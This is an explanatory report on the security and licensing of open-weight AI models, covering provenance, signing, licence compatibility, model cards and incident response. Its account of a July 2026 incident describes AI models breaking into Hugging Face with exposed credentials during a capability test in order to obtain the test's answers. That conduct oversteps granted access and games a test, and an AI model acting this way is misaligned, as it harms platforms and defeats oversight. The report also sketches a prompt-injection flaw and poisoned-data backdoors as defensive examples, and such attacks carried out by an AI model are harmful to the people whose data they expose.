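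Build provenance is a record of how someone produced a file. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it covers who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. Its current build levels are:

- Level 1: a provenance record exists.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
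- Level 3: the service also isolates each build, which makes the record much harder to forge.

An older version of SLSA had four levels, and the highest required two people to review every change. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) still describes that version, so a rule that cites a SLSA level should also name the version.

A high SLSA level is evidence about how software was built, but a flawless build of malicious source code still produces malicious software. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* adds that neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which platform delivered the file to the user. Records for large models are also hard to verify, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training to check them.

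A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, can cover datasets and models as well as software. The list is most useful for security when someone finds a flaw in a component, because users can search their lists instead of inspecting every system. The housing charity could learn from a good list that its chatbot descends from Tamarack. But the publisher may leave something out, and even a complete list is not evidence that the components are safe.

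### Reporting flaws privately

Many weaknesses are honest mistakes. Private vulnerability reporting lets people who find them tell the maintainers confidentially, so that the maintainers can fix them before attackers learn the details. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with flaws its models had found in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

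A published address for security reports doesn't prove that anyone reads them. A project with no reports may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws. Users also remain exposed to a known flaw until they install the fix.

### Checking a model before loading it

Suppose the tenancy-law firm is about to download Tamarack for the first time. It could combine these defences as follows:

1. **Choose the publisher.** The firm starts from the developer's own website, follows the link to the hosting platform and notes the exact account name. It doesn't rely on search results or download counts.
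2. **Fix the version.** It records the identifier of one particular revision, because the file behind a label such as "latest" can change. If the developer lists the file hashes on its own site, the firm copies them from there.
3. **Inspect the contents.** It selects the safetensors file, reads the scan results and looks for Python code. If the model needs custom code, someone reviews it.
4. **Download and verify.** Before loading anything, the firm compares the hashes and checks that the signature covers every file it will use. It also checks that the signer is Tamarack's developer, since an attacker can make a valid signature under another name.
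5. **Check the supporting software.** The firm confirms that each library came from its project's usual build service, and compares the bill of materials with public lists of known flaws.
6. **Load the model in isolation.** The first run takes place on a machine that has no internet access and no stored passwords. The firm then tests the model on its own tasks.

Three attackers try to get past these checks. An impersonator uploads a pickle file containing malware under the account name "Tamarack-Official". A thief with a stolen access token replaces the weights on the genuine Tamarack page with poisoned ones, also in safetensors format. An intruder takes over a library maintainer's account and uploads an altered version of the library, built on the intruder's own computer. Months earlier, someone else had planted poisoned examples in a public dataset that Tamarack's developer used for training.

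| Attack | What it gets past | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonator's copy | Nothing, if the firm starts from the developer's site | The publisher check, with the format check as a second chance |
| Weights replaced by the thief | The publisher, format and malware checks | The signature, because the token doesn't let the thief sign as the developer |
| Altered library | Every check on the model's own files | The build provenance, which is missing or names the wrong builder |
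| Poisoned training data | Every check | Nothing in the list, except by luck during the final tests |

A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data can still have a genuine signature, accurate provenance and a bill of materials that names the dataset correctly, because nobody altered the model after the developer finished training it. A tester could find the backdoor only by happening to use the phrase that triggers it. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it if the developer had published the training data.

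The firm may also be unable to complete the fourth step. If the developer hasn't signed the model and lists the hashes only on the page the thief controls, the replaced weights will also pass the hash check. The best alternative is to get the hashes through another channel, such as by emailing the developer or asking someone who downloaded the model earlier.

### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

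Even a careful user depends on the security of the hosting platform. The break-in at Hugging Face mentioned earlier happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it was running with reduced refusals. The models were trying to get the answers to the test.

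Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company published it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and confirmed that its published software packages were clean.

A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. In the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The intruder had also read some operational records of search queries. OpenAI separately found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

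For people who download models, the most important finding is that the public files were unchanged. The evidence for this comes mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation. If publishers had signed the files, users could have checked this themselves.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It tightened the controls on its computing clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens, and other organisations to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an emergency. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted cyber defenders.

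OpenAI changed how it runs tests. According to its technical report, the company is restricting its research systems to approved network destinations and now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines. It has also extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI wants this monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

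OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the calculation after it knew what to look for. OpenAI has also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype.

### How communities adopt these practices

No authority can make every open-source project sign its files, so most of these practices spread through foundations and industry groups. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, looks after Sigstore and SLSA and publishes a model-signing specification that covers a whole folder of files. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. The main package collections for Python, Java and JavaScript have integrated Sigstore.

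Those signatures show that programmers will sign software if it is easy, but they don't show how many models are signed. Kliukovkin reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF specification to sign the models in its catalogue. Users still have to check the signatures by hand when they download a model, and many probably won't. Kliukovkin has proposed adding an automatic check to KServe, a widely used system for running models.

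The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under the standards body OASIS. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its founding members. The coalition develops shared guidance on topics including the AI supply chain, but other organisations also publish guidance. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, complained that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from different sources. The coalition, SANS, OWASP, NIST and others have started a forum called MOSAIC to work on the problem.

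The Open Secure AI Alliance launched in late July 2026. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that defenders need open models and tools, and describes plans to find and fix vulnerabilities by building on work by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation's Akrites initiative. Members are contributing tools for agent identity, scanning and secure programming. Hugging Face has offered safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which could make the format a more natural default for PyTorch users.

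StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not joined. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, and a group drawn from it had drafted guidelines for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses confidentially. The alliance has a commercial and political interest in open models, and in its launch statement it urged governments not to impose blanket restrictions on them. Membership is a weak measure of adoption, because a company can join without signing any files. A better measure would be the share of members' models that carry a signature covering the whole release.

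Volunteers may have to do much of the extra work of setting up signing, keeping the bill of materials current and answering security reports. AI is likely to increase the number of security reports. In the trials of Z.AI's models described earlier, testers found an average of nine verified flaws in each affected project. Maintainers have to understand each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. European Union law also imposes duties, covered in a later section, on some organisations that support open-source projects.

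Companies that profit from these projects could reduce the burden on maintainers by sending a tested fix with each report and paying for their time. Hosting platforms could help even more by signing files during upload and checking them during download. A volunteer with one small model would then get most of the protection without learning how it works. But anyone who stole an upload token could also get files signed automatically, so the platform would have to ask for separate proof of identity before signing a new version.

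## Making licences, formats and documentation compatible

A model file can be genuine and safe to open but still useless to the person who downloaded it. It may not run on their machine, or its licence may conflict with that of something else they need. The "compatibility" that China's 2025 plan calls for covers both problems.

Technical compatibility means that a model works with other tools, chips and interfaces, and legal compatibility means that someone who combines several parts can obey all their licences at once. Technical failures are often obvious within minutes because the program crashes or produces nonsense, but a licence conflict can go unnoticed for years.

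### Running a model on other tools and chips

Software needs more than the weights to run a model. The safetensors format holds the weights but not the network's design, so the user's software must already include code for that design. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) also stores the sequence of calculations, which lets one program run a model that another program trained. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, puts the weights, the settings and the model's vocabulary in one file.

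Converting a model to another format, like fine-tuning it, creates a file that no longer matches the developer's signature. Conversion to GGUF often includes compression, which stores the weights less precisely and can change the model's behaviour. A careful adapter will therefore sign the converted file and repeat at least some of the safety tests on it.

A common format can also carry security information. GGUF has standard fields for a model's licence and the base model it came from. If the tenancy-law firm filled them in, the housing charity could trace its chatbot to Tamarack without a separate bill of materials, which is easier to lose. A hosting platform could search the same fields to find every derivative of a model with a known flaw. But anyone can edit the fields, so the publisher's signature should cover them.

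Users also need documentation of the model's interface. This describes the request format, the maximum input length, and the chat template, which is the set of markers that separате a user's words from the developer's instructions. Using the wrong template can make a model less accurate and weaken its refusals, because it was trained with different markers.

Many programs that run open models accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so the charity might be able to switch models by changing little more than a web address. But two services that accept the same request can behave differently. Suppose the charity's old service had a filter that marked answers as risky, and the new one has no filter. The charity's software may then treat unmarked answers as safe. Interface documentation should therefore cover safety functions as well as request formats.

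Moving to a different chip usually takes more work. Developers build models with a framework, such as PyTorch, which needs separate low-level routines for each type of chip. Engineers may have to write missing routines, or convert the weights if the new chip doesn't support the original number format. Small numerical differences can add up, so whoever adapts the model should test it again on the new chip.

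A compatibility requirement can widen a market or tie it to one supplier. If a ministry buys only models that run on chips from two unrelated companies, it can change chip supplier later. If it requires one company's chip, developers will concentrate on that chip, and rivals will find it harder to sell theirs.

China has reason to worry about both foreign and domestic suppliers. The newsletter China Policy reports that PyTorch, created by Meta, and TensorFlow, created by Google, together account for about 64% of framework use among Chinese developers. Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore have about 11% each. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong of China's National Information Centre argued that Google designs TensorFlow and its chips for each other, which gives its engineers an advantage outsiders can't match.

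A rule that required MindSpore and Huawei's Ascend chips would reduce the danger from American sanctions, but it would recreate the dependence Wang described, since Huawei makes both. Huawei also optimises its chips for other companies' frameworks, which makes that dependence less likely. A published specification that any chipmaker can implement would make it less likely still.

### The main kinds of licence

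Model releases combine licences that lawyers wrote for software, for creative works and for AI. The table compares the main kinds.

| Kind | Examples | Duties when passing the material on | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and notices | None |
| Reciprocal, also called copyleft or share-alike | GPL, CC BY-SA | Release modified versions under the same terms (the GPL also requires source code) | None |
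| Use-restricted | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Pass the restrictions on | A list of harmful uses |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Credit the author | Commercial use |
| Model-specific and permissive | OpenMDW-1.1 | Keep the licence text and notices | None |

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) let people copy and modify a model but forbid certain uses. A RAIL usually has about 13 restrictions, listed in an annex, according to the think tank CEPA. Some developers write their own community licences instead. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' policies in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* and found that all five forbid illegal uses, harm to others and deception. DeepSeek's policy also forbids military use, and the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion restricts medical and legal uses.

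Licence terms can differ even within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache-2.0, but the 3-billion version under a non-commercial research licence. Google released the code for Gemma 2 under Apache-2.0 but the weights under its own terms. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under Apache-2.0, so licences also change between versions. People therefore have to check the licence of the exact file they use.

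OpenMDW is meant to simplify this. One short licence covers a release's weights, code, data and documentation, and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May and announced that NVIDIA would use it for four families of models. In August, Dolan (2026) asked the Open Source Initiative, on the foundation's behalf, to approve the licence. He said that academic researchers had struggled to work out which licence applied to which part of a release.

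OpenMDW is permissive, but some users may not expect its litigation clause. Anyone who sues claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright loses the right to use them, unless the other side sued first. A novelist who found her books in a model's training data would have to stop using the model if she sued the developer for copyright infringement.

The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected in the same discussion that a user could lose their whole business for failing to perform "an impossible task". She probably meant clearing everyone else's rights in the material, which the licence leaves to the user. She said she would not tell a user that the licence was acceptable as open source.

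### Which derivatives a licence reaches

A copyright licence gives permission for things that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it has little force if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Chae and colleagues think weights probably can't be copyrighted, because copyright requires a human author, although no court has settled the matter. The developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

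It is also unclear which changes legally produce a derivative. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Central Kurdish speech models released under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. The accompanying code converts the models to a less precise number format. No court has decided whether this counts as adaptation, so users have to guess. The study recommends separate licences for recordings, transcripts, weights and code.

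Some licences set their own definitions of a derivative, and they differ most on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. OpenMDW puts no conditions on output. China's OpenAtom Model License, whose text appears in ScanCode LicenseDB, counts a model as a derivative if its developer transferred patterns from the original's parameters or output to make it perform similarly. The OpenAtom Foundation's *FOSS Legal* page dates the licence to September 2024.

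*Output derivatives clause* describes MG-BY-SA, a reciprocal licence that requires distilled models to stay under the same licence and carry a notice of where they came from. One motive for this requirement was the programming company Cursor's undisclosed use of Kimi K2.5 to build its own model, Composer 2. The licence's author concedes that the clause doesn't fit the standard definition of open source. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on OSI's forum, saw no global consensus on such clauses. They would also be hard to enforce, because a model's output doesn't carry a licence label.

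### Combining three licences

Suppose the tenancy-law firm fine-tunes Tamarack on a collection of tenants' questions and answers, then packages the new model with a program that looks up housing statutes, to sell as one product. Tamarack, the collection and the program each have a different licence.

| Part | Main obligation | Does it reach the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamarack, under a RAIL | Nobody may use the model to decide legal cases automatically, and anyone who passes it on must repeat the ban | Yes, because the licence defines fine-tuned models as derivatives |
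| Look-up program, under version 3 of the GPL | Anyone who distributes the program, or a work based on it, must offer the source code and add no further restrictions | Only if the model and the program form a single work |
| Question dataset, under CC BY-NC | Users must credit the authors and may not use the data commercially | Unsettled, because the model may not count as an adaptation of the data |

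The RAIL and the dataset's licence don't conflict. The firm could obey both by giving the model away, crediting the dataset's authors and repeating the ban on automated decisions. But it wants to charge for the model. Even if the fine-tuned model isn't an adaptation of the dataset, the firm copied the dataset to train a commercial product, and that copying may break the licence unless the firm's national law allows it without permission.

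The RAIL and the GPL can conflict. If the firm builds the model into the program so closely that they form a single work, the GPL bars it from adding further restrictions when it distributes the whole, while the RAIL requires it to include a restriction. The firm can't obey both, so it isn't allowed to distribute the combination. The ban on commercial use would conflict with the GPL in the same way if it applied to the model.

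The firm can probably avoid the GPL conflict by running the model as a separate program that exchanges ordinary requests with the look-up tool through a documented interface. Lawyers would usually treat the two as separate works in one package, each under its own licence. Using a GPL program only to train the model wouldn't normally cause a problem either, because the GPL covers a program's output only if that output contains part of the program.

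A firm could also run the look-up program on its own server and send users only the answers. The ordinary GPL wouldn't then require it to offer them the source code, but the Affero GPL would if the firm had modified the program. The RAIL's restrictions would still apply, since RAIL licences usually cover hosted services.

None of this solves the problem with the dataset. The firm has to buy commercial rights from the authors or write its own examples, and then fine-tune Tamarack again, because deleting the dataset doesn't remove its influence from the weights. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports that replacing a model or dataset is often infeasible once developers have built a product around it. The firm should therefore check the licences before it starts training.

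A Chinese standard, GB/T 44272-2024, is meant to make such checks easier. It took effect in March 2025 and, according to China Policy, standardises the structure of open-source licences and the logic for deciding whether they are compatible. Buyers and communities can use it to see what a licence requires and whether they can combine it with another. The standard is voluntary, and it can't remove a conflict between two licences, because only the rights holders can change the terms.

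### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

The housing charity can obey the ban on automated decisions only if it knows about the ban. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's abilities automatically, but somebody has to copy the licence terms to the new model's page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often terms restricting harmful use survive when models are modified. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models and their parents. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with such terms through up to ten steps of modification.

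The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps, a rate that would leave about a fifth still showing one after three steps. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from public records which terms applied to a descendant. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% at seven steps. They call the point where this share drops below 20% the "governance horizon" and place it at seven steps.

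The seven-step figure is less useful than it sounds because the decline was uneven, with the share recovering to more than half at some points between the second and fourth steps. The 38% matters more for most purposes, since it means the records were already inadequate for most models after a single modification. The restriction may still be legally binding on those models, because Xu and colleagues measured what the public could see, not what a court would enforce.

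Developers who merge models by combining their weights may be slightly more likely to drop use restrictions when only some of the parent models had them. In these cases, 6.6% of the merged models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The age of the repositories may explain part of the difference.

Software packages lose less of the original licence's restrictiveness. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of Python packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on packages under the GPL. Average restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They attribute the difference to packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable form. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

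Xu and colleagues also simulated possible remedies on hosting platforms. When a platform copied the parent's restrictions to derivatives without a clear licence, the horizon didn't move until the platform had covered well over half of those derivatives, because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average, though the results varied widely.

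Part of that improvement comes from the simulation's rules. When a model had no ancestor with clear terms, the simulation labelled it restricted. An outsider could then find definite terms on the model's page, though the original developer might never have wanted a restriction. A platform that adopted this default would complete its records but hinder people who want to use those models freely. It would be fairer to ask the publisher first and label the model "unknown" if nobody answers.

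### Missing and misleading licences

Entire licences can be missing, as well as individual restrictions. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. They found that 62.3% included at least one part with no declared licence. When no licence is declared, the owner normally keeps all rights.

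The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0, and 1,656 of the applications identified use it. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and another three have share-alike terms. A developer who reads only the model's label would not know about either problem.

Jewitt and colleagues also found that when every part had a licence, permissive terms were kept from the dataset through to the application in 95.1% of cases, while each category with stronger obligations was kept in less than 7%. Of 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, 314 had a different type of licence from the model.

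These figures overstate the number of violations. An application's licence normally covers the programmer's own code, and a program that merely downloads StarCoder by name can have a permissive licence without changing StarCoder's terms. The problem is that the next user may see only the application's licence label and never learn of StarCoder's restrictions. The audit covered only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

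Even a correctly labelled dataset or model may come without the text of its licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full text was missing from 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models with permissive labels. Only 3.2% of the models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. MIT and Apache-2.0 require people who redistribute the material to include the licence, so leaving it out may put later users outside its terms.

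A developer who labelled a model "MIT" would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on that label. But someone who adapts the model can't pass on a copyright notice that the developer never supplied. A platform could easily fix this by adding the standard text when a publisher chooses a licence and asking for the copyright holder's name.

Software can find some licence conflicts automatically. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with almost 200 licence clauses and reports that it can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool can give wrong results if the licence labels it reads are wrong. Users may also not be looking for such a tool. In a sample of Hugging Face discussions that *When Models Meet Users* (2026) analysed, five concerned licensing and 61 concerned how to call a model from code.

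### Model cards and the proposed safety card

Model cards could pass on the restrictions and test results that adapters need, but developers fill them in unevenly. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. More popular models didn't have more thorough documentation.

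Chae and colleagues measured safety coverage by searching the cards for keywords, which probably overstates the coverage. They found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards. The keywords for that category include any form of "capability", so a card that praised a model's reasoning capabilities would count.

They propose a separate safety card, which would record:

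- the base model, any merging, and any other models whose output or feedback shaped the training;
- how the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and whether people or another AI judged the results;
- how the model responded to direct requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks;
- how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards, and with which method;
- known failures, and what nobody has tested.

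The card makes benchmark scores optional and gives more weight to where the model came from. This would help the tenancy-law firm, which could learn that Tamarack's refusals came from training on another company's model and might share that model's weaknesses. The card would be less useful to a buyer comparing two models, because each developer would choose its own tests.

The proposal is stronger on derivative models. An adapter could refer to the original card but not copy it, and would have to retest safety after significant changes. A small firm would have to spot-check at least the most important cases. The card should also include the file's hash to show which version someone tested. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures for cards as future work.

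Developers would still be reporting on themselves. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. They also warn against adding so many questions that nobody reads the answers, although their own template runs to several pages. A platform could fill in the base model and file details automatically, leaving whoever adapted the model to describe their changes and tests.

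### For and against use restrictions

Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can only inform people, so developers also need a use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. Permissive licences are poorly suited to this. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for Qwen but releases most of the models under Apache-2.0, which already grants everyone broad rights. Chae and colleagues therefore drafted a version of Apache-2.0 for models with the use policy attached, but this kind of licence would not meet OSI's definition of open source.

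Supporters say that a written restriction shows honest users where the limits are and gives the developer grounds for a legal claim. It also gives a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a derivative advertised for a forbidden purpose. Many developers have found this persuasive. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) cites a study in which the share of models whose licences had such restrictions rose from almost zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022.

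Opponents reply that such restrictions burden legitimate users rather than the people they are meant to stop. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says that unfamiliar and unclear restrictions create a legal risk that real open-source licences don't. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) also objects that restrictive licences exclude groups of users and kinds of use. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because they can't tell whether a ban on "medical advice" covers a tool that summarises patients' notes, while a criminal planning to break into the hospital's network will ignore the licence.

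A licence restriction's effect depends on whom the developer wants to stop. A large cloud company has a public address, a legal department and a reputation to protect, so it will probably comply or negotiate. An anonymous attacker who has downloaded a copy and is already committing a crime risks almost nothing more by breaking the licence. Chae and colleagues leave open how researchers could measure whether restrictions reduce misuse.

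A developer who wants restrictions should therefore keep them few and specific, use standard wording and put them in the licence, where people adapting the model are most likely to see them. When deciding whether the weights are safe to publish, the developer should assume that anyone determined to misuse the model will ignore all of the restrictions.

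## Monitoring and responding after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o chatbot. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

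Several things can still reduce the harm. The times below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Action | Who can do it | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Developer, hosting platforms, security agencies | Within hours, for people who see the warning |
| Filter requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | The same day |
| Remove a listing | Hosting platform or uploader | Minutes after the decision, for new downloads only |
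| Publish a corrected model | Developer, then each adapter | Days or weeks, and often months further downstream |
| Find harmful derivatives | Platforms and researchers | Hours if the page names the parent model, otherwise weeks or never |
| Trace a copy or an output to its source | Developer and specialist researchers | Days, if an identifying mark has survived |
| Share an incident report | Anyone who sees the problem | Days, in private at first |
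| Strengthen the targets of misuse | Software maintainers, banks, DNA suppliers, governments | Days for a software patch, years for some biological defences |

Only the last of these works against someone who already has the model and wants to misuse it, because a repaired browser, for example, resists an attack no matter which model wrote the attack.

### Dividing the work

The non-profit Partnership on AI held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024 on who should do these jobs. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* sets out the result, dividing 15 measures among four groups. Its main assignments are:

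| Group | Prevent | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Filter training data, test for misuse, stage the release, guide users | Watch public forums, take incident reports | Decide when to stop supporting a model |
| Model adapters | Add safeguards suited to the new use | Support the others' monitoring | Support the others' response |
| Hosting services | Moderate uploaded models | Take incident reports, monitor models they run online | Remove models, suspend accounts |
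| Application developers | Filter content, label AI output | Monitor use of the application | Cut off abusive users |

In the scheme, Tamarack's developer is a provider, the tenancy-law firm is an adapter, and the housing charity is an application developer. The scheme's weak point is that it gives adapters only a supporting role in detection and response. The charity depends on the firm for corrections to Tamarack, so the firm needs its own duty to watch for warnings and pass on fixes. Partnership on AI does say that adapters may deserve closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

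It also distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse. Better documentation and corrected models help careless users, who would rather not cause harm. For deliberate misuse, it puts more emphasis on public preparations, such as security procedures in biology laboratories.

### Why problems go unseen

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI systems are hard to monitor once they are in use. The report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

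One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The main reason, according to the papers Rao and colleagues reviewed, is that no central organisation sees how people use an open model. Participants also said many organisations don't check whether people are using fine-tuned versions of their models to make child sexual abuse material, even where their terms forbid it.

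Other obstacles affect closed models too. Participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. The public incident databases use different criteria, and companies have little incentive to report their own failures. Participants also did not agree on who should monitor a system or who should repair it after an incident.

Privacy also limits monitoring. The housing charity's logs would be the best evidence of an attack on its chatbot, but they contain tenants' personal problems, and the charity may have no legal right to send them to Tamarack's developer. The charity could instead report the kind of attack, the time and the model version, with an invented example that triggers the same fault. The developer could usually reproduce the problem from that.

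### A flaw in a model with 400 derivatives

Suppose a researcher discovers that a phrase makes Tamarack follow any instruction that comes after it, even inside a document a user has asked it to summarise. An attacker could hide the phrase in a letter to the charity and make the chatbot reveal other tenants' files. Tamarack now has 400 publicly listed derivatives and an unknown number of private ones.

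1. On the first day, the researcher writes privately to the developer. The "report" button on a Hugging Face model page would be a poor choice, because it opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains. The developer reproduces the fault and tests a sample of derivatives, since fine-tuning may have changed the effect.
2. On the second day, the developer tells the companies that run Tamarack as an online service, the security teams of the hosting platforms and a national cybersecurity agency. The online services can block the phrase at once and protect many people. The developer doesn't yet write to all 400 adapters, because a secret shared with 400 strangers will probably leak.
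3. On the fifth day, the developer publishes a warning, a filter, the hashes of the affected files and, if it is ready, a corrected model. Anyone who reads the filter learns the phrase, so the platforms should flag affected models and message their owners at the same moment. If attackers are already using the phrase, the developer should warn everyone immediately, even without a corrected model.
4. Over the next few weeks, adapters repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the result. The charity uses the filter in the meantime, or switches the chatbot off if the filter fails.
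5. After three months, the developer counts how many derivatives have been corrected, contacts the owners of the rest and publishes an incident report.

The platform that hosts Tamarack can reach only some of the copies:

| Copies | Number | What the platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own listings that name Tamarack as the parent | 220 | Flag them and message the owners within hours |
| Its own listings that don't name a parent | 60 | Act once someone has traced them |
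| Listings on other platforms | 120 | Ask the other platforms to act |
| Copies on private machines | Unknown | Nothing, unless the owner sees the warning |

The platform can deal with just over half of the listed derivatives on the day of the announcement. Downloaded copies of those derivatives remain, and under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company won't delete other users' copies even when an account closes.

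The platform would do better to flag the old versions than to delete them. Deleting them would break programs that fetch a model by name, remove the page where users might have seen the warning, and deprive researchers of the faulty version they need to check the repair. Blocking ordinary downloads, with exceptions for researchers, is a reasonable compromise.

The charity has good reason to install the correction because the flaw endangers its own tenants. If the phrase had instead unlocked help with hacking, a criminal would keep using the old file. The developer would then do more good by telling software maintainers which attacks the model makes easier.

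### Tracing copies and outputs

Signatures don't carry over to derivatives, so finding the 60 unlabelled ones requires evidence from the models themselves. Casper and colleagues describe several methods.

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. The software that runs a language model can add one by slightly favouring certain words, but anyone with the weights can run the model without that step. More durable methods put the mark in the weights. A developer can train in what is often called a fingerprint, a distinctive answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the model's parameters. In lineage tracing, which needs no preparation, a researcher compares the weights of two models statistically to see whether one could have come from the other.

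| Method | After compression or fine-tuning | After merging with another model | After distillation into a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added when the model runs | Lost if the user leaves out the step | Lost if the user leaves out the step | Unreliable |
| Mark in the weights | Sometimes survives | Sometimes survives | Usually lost |
| Lineage tracing | Often works with a single parent | Largely unsolved | Largely unsolved |

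Combined changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning, are even harder for marks to survive, and researchers have no standard test for comparing how well marks survive them. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also choose the changes that damage its mark most.

Casper and colleagues point out that charting a whole platform such as Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. An emergency search is much easier because the platform only has to compare Tamarack with models of the same design. The platform should treat a match as a reason to investigate, since these tests can produce false alarms and a small company could lose its customers over a wrong accusation.

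Tracing outputs is less useful for identifying who misused a model. Even a perfect watermark in a scam email would show only that Tamarack wrote it, not which of the many people with a copy sent it. The Partnership on AI found no robust way to mark text from either open or closed models, although it considered the methods for images, audio and video promising.

Developers could also attach cryptographic proof of how they trained a model, for example that they excluded certain data, but this still takes far too much computation for large models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of any provenance method. Some developers may use one without saying so, but then platforms can't search for the mark.

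### Models with their safeguards removed

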